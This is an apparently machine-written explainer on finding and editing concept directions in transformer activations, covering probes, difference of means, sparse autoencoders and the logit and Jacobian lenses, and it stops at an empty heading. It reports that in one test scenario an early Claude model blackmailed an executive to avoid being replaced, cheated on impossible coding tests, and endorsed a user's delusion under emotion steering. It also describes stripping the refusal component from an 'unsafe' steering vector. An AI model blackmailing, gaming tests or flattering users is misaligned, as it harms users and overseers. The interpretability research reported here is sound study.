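# Locating and editing concepts in transformer activations with directions at chosen token positions

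## Activations, token positions and concepts as directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It takes in the text as a series of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation is a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts a person would recognise, such as a sentiment, a language or the US state of Texas, correspond to directions in that space. An activation that lies further along the Texas direction represents Texas more strongly.

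Researchers can therefore measure how much of a concept an activation contains. They can also change that amount while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Both operations require choosing a token position and a layer, because each activation belongs to one token at one layer, and a concept that is easy to detect at one position or layer may be absent at the next.

### The grid

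*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Its activations form a grid, with one column for each token, one row for each layer and one activation in each cell. Below the first row is each token's embedding, a starting vector that depends only on the token and its position in the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a text of ten tokens fills 960 cells above the embeddings.

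Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Only attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the activations of the current token and each earlier token by a matrix to get a "value" vector for each. It adds these vectors up, giving some tokens more weight than others. Then it multiplies the sum by a second matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. The weights come from comparing the current token's activation with the others, so one computation determines which tokens a head reads from and another determines what it copies from them. This is how the vector for "bank" comes to reflect the words "mud" and "fish" earlier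 in the sentence. The MLP transforms each token's vector on its own.

Neither part overwrites anything. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that an activation is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have written. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Leaving out a rescaling step that comes before each part, one layer does this:

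$$a_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a_{\ell,t})$$

Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

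The two equations also determine which activations an edit can affect. Suppose a researcher changes $h_{\ell,t}$. Columns to the left of $t$ stay the same because they never take column $t$ as an input, and the other cells in row $\ell$ stay the same because they are computed from the row below, which has not changed. In row $\ell+1$, the residual stream carries the edit to column $t$, and attention can carry it to any later column where a head gives position $t$ some weight. The same argument applies to each row above, so an edit can affect only higher layers, at the edited token and later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, relies on this fact when it traces a small disturbance at position $t$ to the final layer at every position from $t$ onwards. An edit in the top row changes one next-token prediction and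 no other activation.

### A prompt with a hidden step

A short example makes the grid concrete, and later sections return to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would get there by way of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might do the same. Or it might have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it skips the state altogether. (Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes at once.)

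The layout of the grid limits where Texas could be represented. If each word is one token, the columns for "capital", "state" and "containing" are to the left of "Dallas", so nothing in them can depend on which city the prompt names. If the model infers Texas from Dallas, it must do so in the "Dallas" column or the "is" column, and its prediction is read from the top of the "is" column. The model might infer Texas in the "Dallas" column, and an attention head might then copy it to "is". Or attention might copy only Dallas to "is", and the model might infer Texas there. The model could even get from Dallas to Austin within the "Dallas" column before copying anything to "is", since "capital" is available from the left. These routes produce the same answer and differ only in which positions and layers hold Texas.

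A single prompt is weak evidence for a general claim, and researchers have since built sets of prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) contains 100 on the same template. In half of them the hidden step is a US state, as in Birmingham to Alabama to Montgomery, and in the other half it is a country other than the US, as in Toronto to Canada to Ottawa. The hidden step and the answer can be hard to tell apart. For Cancun they are Mexico and Mexico City, so a trace of "Mexico" inside the model could belong to either.

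### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept is a direction is older than the transformer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues on the word vectors of earlier language models. In these models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding a fixed vector, "woman" minus "man", to "king" would give a result near "queen". The pattern was patchy from the start. With GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly 75% of such analogies came out right on one kind of test and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

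Earlier word-embedding models had a single vector per word. A transformer computes a new vector for every token at every layer, so it was not obvious that directions would still represent concepts. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues stated the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In 2023 Turner and colleagues applied this idea in a method called activation addition. They added a direction to a model's activations as it ran, which shifted the sentiment of its output from negative to positive. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

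For a single layer, the hypothesis says that the activation at position $t$ has the form

$$h_t = b + \sum_i c_{i,t}\, v_i$$

Here $b$ is the bias, a constant vector shared by all activations at that layer. Each $v_i$ is a concept direction, and the coefficient $c_{i,t}$ is the amount of concept $i$ at position $t$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same sum without the bias. The directions are fixed, and only the coefficients vary from token to token. In the Dallas prompt, the Texas direction is the same at "Dallas" and "capital", but on this view its coefficient at "capital" should be near zero. Editing a concept then means changing its coefficient at chosen positions and leaving the other terms alone.

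A sum of concept vectors doesn't record their order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that if a vector is just the sum of the concepts 2, 1 and 7, it is the same for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. The vector must therefore include something more to record which item goes where. A concept may also change direction when attention moves it to another token. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes heads that read a concept X at one token and write "the previous token was X" at the next, as a distinct concept with its own direction. So the Texas concept found at "Dallas" and the one that attention moves to "is" may need different terms in the sum.

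Researchers disagree about how much of a model the formula covers. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which several transformers arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one concept at a time, for a stated model, layer and set of texts. That seems right, and it suits editing well, since each edit targets a particular concept.

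### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A model that can discuss nearly anything presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

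A high-dimensional space can hold far more directions than it has dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly. Garg and colleagues give a bound for directions chosen at random. In 10,000 dimensions, the bound allows about 50 billion directions when no two can have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value, which keeps every angle within about six degrees of a right angle.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose the directions for Texas and Oklahoma have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and an activation contains Texas with coefficient 2 and no Oklahoma. The activation's projection onto the Oklahoma direction, which is the dot product of the two, is still 0.6. Someone who reads concepts by projection will therefore find some Oklahoma in the activation, and removing it will also remove some Texas. Projections match coefficients only when the directions are at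 right angles, and under superposition the directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

Models can tolerate this because few concepts are present at any one time. Text about the Eiffel Tower rarely needs quantum physics, as Beckmann and Queloz put it. Garg and colleagues show that if at most $k$ concepts are active, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, then the error in reading any concept stays below $k\mu$. With an overlap of 0.1 and five active concepts, the error is at most 0.5. With 25 active concepts it could reach 2.5, which is larger than any true value, but only if all the overlaps shifted the reading in the same direction. To keep the error under a fixed limit, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of $k$ but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so a model can represent a very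 large number of concepts far more easily than it can have many active at once. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better if the reading is linear. With non-linear reading, the number of dimensions only has to grow roughly in proportion to $k$.

Their analysis also implies that a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one to add when editing. A concept has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation recovers the amount of the concept. These two vectors can differ. In their example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet each probe recovers the amount of its own concept perfectly, because the cat probe is at right angles to the happy representation vector and the happy probe is at right angles to the cat one. In an extreme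 construction, the probe and representation vectors of the same concept are almost at right angles to each other. The two vectors nearly coincide when both have length close to one, but a real model may not meet this condition.

A single neuron can respond to many unrelated things even when the directions of features don't overlap. If the directions were perpendicular but none lined up with a neuron, neurons would respond to several features without any interference between those features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of features, not the responses of neurons.

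### Readable, used, stored

"The model represents Texas at the Dallas token" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

It can mean that Texas is readable there, that is, some linear function of the activation distinguishes prompts that involve Texas from prompts that do not. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The result depends heavily on choosing the right concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, because the activations represented the board relative to the player. High probe accuracy does not show whether any later layer uses what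 the probe found.

To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see the corresponding change in the output. *Verbalizable Representations* describes an experiment in which changing a readable concept affected only some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages and did several tasks with each. For a Spanish passage, the concept "Spanish" was readable at similar rates in every task. The researchers then replaced it with "French" across the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must draw on information about the language in some other form to continue the passage, so the result shows only that it did not use this direction for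 this task.

A direction can also work for both measuring and intervening on a concept in one kind of text, but fail in another. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat measurement and intervention as separate requirements, and note that directions learned from one prompt style or dataset often work poorly for both on other prompts or data.

A model stores facts in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and computes its activations afresh for each text. Beckmann and Queloz make the same distinction, saying that a feature appears in activations but is encoded in the weights and biases. Suppose an edit at "Dallas" replaces Texas with California and the model answers "Sacramento". The later layers evidently used the state to find the capital. But the edit changed no weights, and if the researcher runs the prompt again without it, the model answers "Austin".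 The links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin were in the weights throughout, and the edit only changed which fact about capitals the model used.

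## Finding a concept's direction from contrasting examples

To replace Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, a researcher first needs a vector for each state. Researchers can derive one from vocabulary tokens, but they more often start with two sets of texts, one that involves the concept and one that doesn't. For Texas, one set might contain sentences about Houston and El Paso, and the other the same sentences with Denver and Boise instead. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records activations at a chosen layer and token, and looks for a direction that separates them. That direction can also reflect any other difference between the two sets, whichever method is used to find it.

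### Difference of means

The simplest method averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S_+|}\sum_{h \in S_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_-|}\sum_{h \in S_-} h$$

Here $S_+$ holds the activations from texts with the concept and $S_-$ those from texts without it. Computing $v$ requires no training. If the texts come in pairs, $v$ is also the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the differences between paired activations.

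Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two texts with the concept have activations (4,2,1) and (6,2,3), and two without it have (1,0,1) and (3,0,3). The averages are (5,2,2) and (2,0,2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3,2,0). Its third coordinate is 0 because that coordinate has the same average in both sets, though it varies within each. Now suppose the second coordinate tracks prompt length, and the texts with the concept happened to be longer. The direction then reflects length as well as the concept. The dot product with (3,2,0) is 16 and 22 for the texts with the concept, and 3 and 9 for the others, so the midpoint between the two averages is 12.5. A very long prompt without the concept, with activation (1,5,1), scores 13 and would be wrongly classified as having it. Comparison texts of the same length, with activations (1,2,1) and (3,2,3), would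 have given the direction (3,0,0), which doesn't depend on length.

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the differences in activations over many paired texts and adds the result to the model's activations. An earlier method, activation addition, used a single pair, which is rarely enough to isolate a concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and place in a pack of cards. Their method scales every difference to length one before summing, so that a few large differences can't dominate the sum.

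Pairs help most when both texts share the same content. Labels on individual texts are enough to compute the two averages, but *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends contrasting alternatives for the same input where they exist, because this reduces the influence of content. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of unbalanced content on ten concepts. Each concept had two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. When the vector was computed by subtracting the overall average from the concept's average, the steering score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the unbalanced set. The vector from the unbalanced set mostly represented topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction. Removing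 the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. This requires knowing the topics, but a method that used only the concept labels reached 0.543.

The answer itself can be a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If a model's mistakes fall mostly on one of the two answers, contrasting its successes with its failures largely contrasts the answers. Adding the resulting vector may then push the model towards one label regardless of what the sentences mean, and this may look like better reasoning.

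### Probes and principal components

A linear probe learns to predict the labels from the same activations. Logistic regression, the usual choice, models the probability of the concept given an activation $h$ as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise the prediction error (cross-entropy), and $w$ serves as the concept direction.

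On the four activations above, a probe with very little regularisation would end up close to the direction (3,4,−3), which leaves the widest gap between the two sets. Both texts with the concept score 17 and both without it score 0. This direction separates the training data perfectly, but its largest weight is on prompt length, and it has a negative weight on the third coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the third coordinate makes the reading cleaner by cancelling variation it shares with the first, but adding the vector to an activation would needlessly lower the third coordinate. This is a small example of the difference Garg and colleagues describe between the vector that detects a concept and the vector that represents it. Nguyen and Leng cite a study of truthfulness in which steering with probe weights worked much worse than steering with activation differences.

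Principal component analysis of the paired differences $\delta_i$ finds the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i (u \cdot \delta_i)^2$, the direction along which the differences are largest overall. Standard implementations first subtract the average difference, which would remove the concept itself. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) avoids this by including each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. The sign of $u$ is arbitrary, so the researcher has to use the labels to decide which way it points.

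Unlike the difference of means, the first principal component depends on how the texts are paired. In the example, both original pairs differ by (3,2,0), so the component also has that direction. If the pairings are swapped, the differences become (5,2,2) and (1,2,−2). Their average is still (3,2,0), but the first principal component is now proportional to (13,6,4) and includes the irrelevant third coordinate. The method also doesn't remove confounds. In the sentence-judging task, a vector from principal components failed in the same way as the difference of means, and accuracy on the "follows from" examples dropped to 44.2%.

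Some comparisons of these methods don't test how well each direction captures its concept. The study with the doubled differences used principal components because they gave the least similar directions for an empathetic and a formal style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41, against 0.49 for logistic regression and 0.53 for the difference of means. Two directions can have a low cosine similarity even if neither captures its style well. Steering with each vector and judging the output is more informative.

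### Which token to record

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of method. In the Dallas prompt, the activation at "capital" would be useless for finding Texas because it can't depend on the city. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common options, the last token of the prompt and an average over the response tokens. The study used a language model to write five pairs of contrasting prompts per concept and combined each pair with 100 questions, giving 500 differences at every layer. The response averages produced better steering vectors.

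A third option is to use the model's attention to choose the token. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested this on 512 concepts: fears, beloved places, personas, fields of expertise and moods. For each concept they used 400 prompts about general statements, half of which began with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." All the prompts ended in the same four tokens: the marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a newline.

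On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, vectors from the closing marker steered moods 99.0% of the time but fears only 10.3%. Vectors from the opening marker steered moods 72.5% of the time and fears 74.5%. Because no single token worked well for everything, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately at each layer, taking whichever of the four attended most to the prefix.

Davarmanesh and colleagues next changed the labels. A prefix about a fear of snakes strongly affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but has little effect on the answer to "What color is the sky?" A standard probe still gives both prompts the label 1. They replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the prefix. These "soft" labels work only with methods that learn from labels, such as regression or the recursive feature machine (RFM), a non-linear predictor that finds the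 input direction to which its predictions are most sensitive.

| Method | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention | With soft labels too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 49.4% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| First principal component | 40.9% | 49.1% | 73.8% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 55.1% | 69.7% | not reported |
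| Linear regression | 40.2% | 34.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The previous standard, RFM at the closing marker, scored 49.3%, and the combined changes raised this to 94.8%. The choice of token contributed 29 percentage points, though just switching to the opening marker everywhere would have gained 12 of those. Soft labels contributed another 17. The soft-label runs tried a wider range of steering strengths, which might have inflated their scores, but giving the hard-label runs the same range hardly changed theirs. A new method for choosing which layers to steer added nothing on this model, where steering all of them worked best. RFM itself mattered little, beating the difference of means by only four points with the same tokens and hard labels.

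The 95% is an average over five test questions per concept, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each question's score is the best across all steering strengths, so using one strength fixed in advance should give a lower average. Soft labels need enough data. On Llama-3.1-70B, they lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they helped slightly only with three times as many prompts.

### Directions that mix concepts

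A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any concept labels. It takes in a large collection of activations and learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few at a time:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the activation $x$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a candidate concept direction, or feature, and someone must then work out what it represents. The training objective doesn't include the concept a researcher cares about, so the dictionary may split that concept over several features or leave it out. Some features are noise. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found on their steering benchmark, AxBench, that even simple baselines outperformed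 sparse autoencoders.

An SAE can still be useful for splitting a difference-of-means vector into parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from the concept set with its nearest neighbour in the other set and trained a small SAE, with 16 features, on the differences. One of their vectors contrasted medical question-answering with general instructions. When they added it to Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs drifted towards immune signalling, mouse models, scientific studies and even traffic fuel consumption. Individual SAE features, such as one for cell signalling and another for medical treatment, were more consistent. Some of that consistency comes from using language models to discard unclear and duplicate features, but in most settings the SAE features still beat randomly chosen differences filtered the same way.

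A second experiment tested whether the parts affect behaviour. Hiramatsu and colleagues built an "unsafe" vector by contrasting very harmful exchanges with safe ones. Adding it should have made the models comply with harmful requests, but in three of four combinations of model and layer it didn't raise the compliance score at all. The SAE had found features for rejecting requests or calling them illegal, and because it can only add features, not subtract them, the vector must have contained these. Removing the rejection component from the vector raised the score from 0.057 to 0.352 at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.014 to 0.084 at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changed it in the later layers of either model. So the rejection component had partly offset the vector's intended effect, at least in the middle layers.

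In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) object to using a single direction. They pool activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and build a matrix that keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and damps the rest. In two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions contained at least 95% of the difference-of-means vector for sentiment. The matrix also keeps stylistic and contextual variation, which they count as an advantage, but for anyone trying to edit only one concept, this variation is the same contamination described earlier.

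### Directions that fail on new text

Karlekar and colleagues deliberately added a confound to see how much it would distort a direction. They looked for grammatical number in GPT-2 with phrases like "The boy" and "The boys". In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects stood alone, and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause such as "that the father visits". On new phrases with the same pattern, the difference of means identified grammatical number correctly 93.3% of the time. When the researchers reversed the pattern, accuracy fell to 6.0%, so the direction reflected almost exclusively whether the clause was present. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 19.2%.

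Their remedy, CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), fits a direction $w_0$ that all contexts share, plus a correction $w_z^{\perp}$ for each context $z$, at right angles to it. The score for an activation is

$$c = \hat{w}_0 \cdot h + \hat{w}_z^{\perp} \cdot h + b$$

where the hats mean that both vectors have length one. The shared direction alone reached 84.5% on the reversed phrases. It also carried over to a new dataset of harmful and harmless requests, where it classified 79.7% correctly in Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best rival method. But CARE needs a context label for every training example, so it can only protect against confounds that someone has already thought of. It doesn't always succeed even then: for harmful requests in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction was right only 44.5% of the time after the reversal, which is worse than guessing.

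The difference of means that scored 6.0% as a detector was also the most effective direction in that test for changing which verb form GPT-2 gave the higher probability. After the edit, the original form was 0.31 times as likely as the opposite one, while with CARE's directions the original form remained more likely. The vector probably contained both number and clause structure, which would explain both results. Adding it changes both, and the change in number affects the verb, but a single dot product can't separate the two. Across all 30 settings, CARE gave the strongest edits in 19 and the difference of means in 11.

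Clean data won't help if a concept's direction changes with context. Robertson and colleagues measured this by comparing activation differences across questions. For some of their 20 concepts, the contrasting prompts gave similar directions within each question, but those directions varied from question to question, so their average fit no question well. Concepts whose directions varied more between questions had lower peak steering performance, with a correlation of −0.46. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering was less reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped along the line through their means. Researchers can check for this overlap before steering.

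### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the largest worked example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate" (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then subtracted the average across all emotions. Since every emotion had the same topics, this largely cancels out topic, along with whatever all emotional stories have in common. To reduce noise further, they found the principal components that explained half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them from each vector. They think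 some confounds probably remain.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose was raised from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user was still cheerful. The activity was also local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words rather than one character's mood through the whole text. Activity at the colon just before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

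Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a character's lasting mood. They trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention what they felt. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, where chance is 7%. They hesitated to read this as evidence of a lasting mood, so they ran the probe on ordinary documents, where the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. The probe had probably fitted quirks of the training dialogues.

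Steering showed that the story-based vectors influence what the model does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that named an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated with how well the vector's activity predicted the model's preferences without steering ($r = 0.85$), so the same directions worked for both reading and editing.

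Adding or subtracting emotion vectors also changed how often the model behaved harmfully. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero. In coding tasks with impossible tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they added it at 10%. Some of the steered transcripts showed no sign of desperation.

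Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but at higher strengths the rate fell again because the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it with no threat to make. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to endorse a user's delusion, and subtracting it made the replies harsher.

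## Finding a concept's direction from the model's vocabulary

Sofroniew and colleagues needed 1,200 stories for every emotion word to build their emotion vectors. The model's vocabulary offers a starting point that requires no example text. The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and each row is a vector of the same length as an activation. Apart from a rescaling, the model's final score for "Texas" is the dot product of the last activation with the Texas vector. That vector is therefore already a Texas direction in the top row of the grid. Finding the matching direction is harder in earlier layers, where an edit can still influence how the model reaches its answer.

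### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, uses the same rows at every layer:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. This is a fair approximation near the top of the model, since few layers remain.

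*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are weak continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens fails at earlier layers because layers also move information from one direction to another. An attention head may read Texas along one direction and write it along a different one. The layer 10 direction that leads the model to output "Texas" may have almost no overlap with the Texas row of the unembedding matrix, so the logit lens would give it a score near zero.

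### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures what the later layers do to a direction. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final-layer activation at the same or a later position $t'$ then changes by approximately

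$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over prompts, starting positions and all later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

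Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns changes in the final activation into changes in token scores. If $w_q$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $q$, the token's J-lens direction at layer $\ell$ is $v_q = J_\ell^{\top} w_q$. To read an activation, the researcher computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t}))$ and sorts the tokens by score. Without the rescaling, each token's score is $v_q \cdot h_{\ell,t}$, the same dot product that a probe uses, computed for every token in the vocabulary. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

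Suppose activations had two numbers and the Texas row were (1,0). On one prompt the later layers add twice the second number to the first, and on another they change nothing. The two Jacobians and their average are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens direction for Texas is then (1,1). An activation of (0,3) scores 0 on the logit lens and 3 on the J-lens. Suppose instead that the later layers subtract twice the second number on the second prompt. The effects cancel, so the average is the identity and the J-lens direction goes back to (1,0).

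A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt, which the averaging is meant to cancel. In the Dallas prompt, strengthening Texas probably raises the score of "Austin", because the answer is a capital city. Other texts that involve Texas continue in different ways, so averaging over a thousand ordinary texts should weaken the link to "Austin" while preserving the link to "Texas" itself.

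Later positions matter because a concept is often useful long before the model could say it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses this in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up what it knows about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, at the "Jordan" token, before it has read that the question is about sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there but likely to appear later. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single token score only slightly better than the logit lens on the original tests, and he attributes the rest of the gain to later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the variants as fairly consistent with one another,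 so how much later tokens help is less certain than why they would.

In *J-Space*, the J-lens readout for the spider prompt contains "spiders" from layer 21, five layers earlier than the logit lens readout does. "Spiders" is the top concept in layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the readout shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

### What survives the averaging

An average of many matrices may resemble none of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the average Jacobian with individual ones in four open models and found that their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, were clearly different. They then worked out which directions keep a large effect after averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one,

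$$\|J_\ell\, v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect of a small push along $v$ on the final activations. The other two, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and $\rho_c$ is high if it stays the same across contexts. A document's topic has a steady effect on the words that follow, whereas the effect of a word's grammatical type varies from token to token and largely averages out. In the version of the two-number example where the effects cancel, the second coordinate's effect has an average size of 2.24 but a $\rho_c$ of only 0.45, so the effect that remains after averaging is 1.

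On held-out text, the leading J-lens directions were more consistent than random ones in all four models. Principal components of the activations did surprisingly well when judged only by effect size, and matched the J-lens on Qwen3-14B after the first five directions. Because the formula takes an average, it may largely miss a concept that a model relies on heavily in one kind of text but uses differently everywhere else.

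Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation, in which the J-lens is roughly a least-squares fit from activations to outputs. Ostrow and colleagues object that the derivation assumes Gaussian activations, but real activations have extreme outliers. The objection matters because an existing lens fitted by regression behaves quite differently from the J-lens.

### The tuned lens

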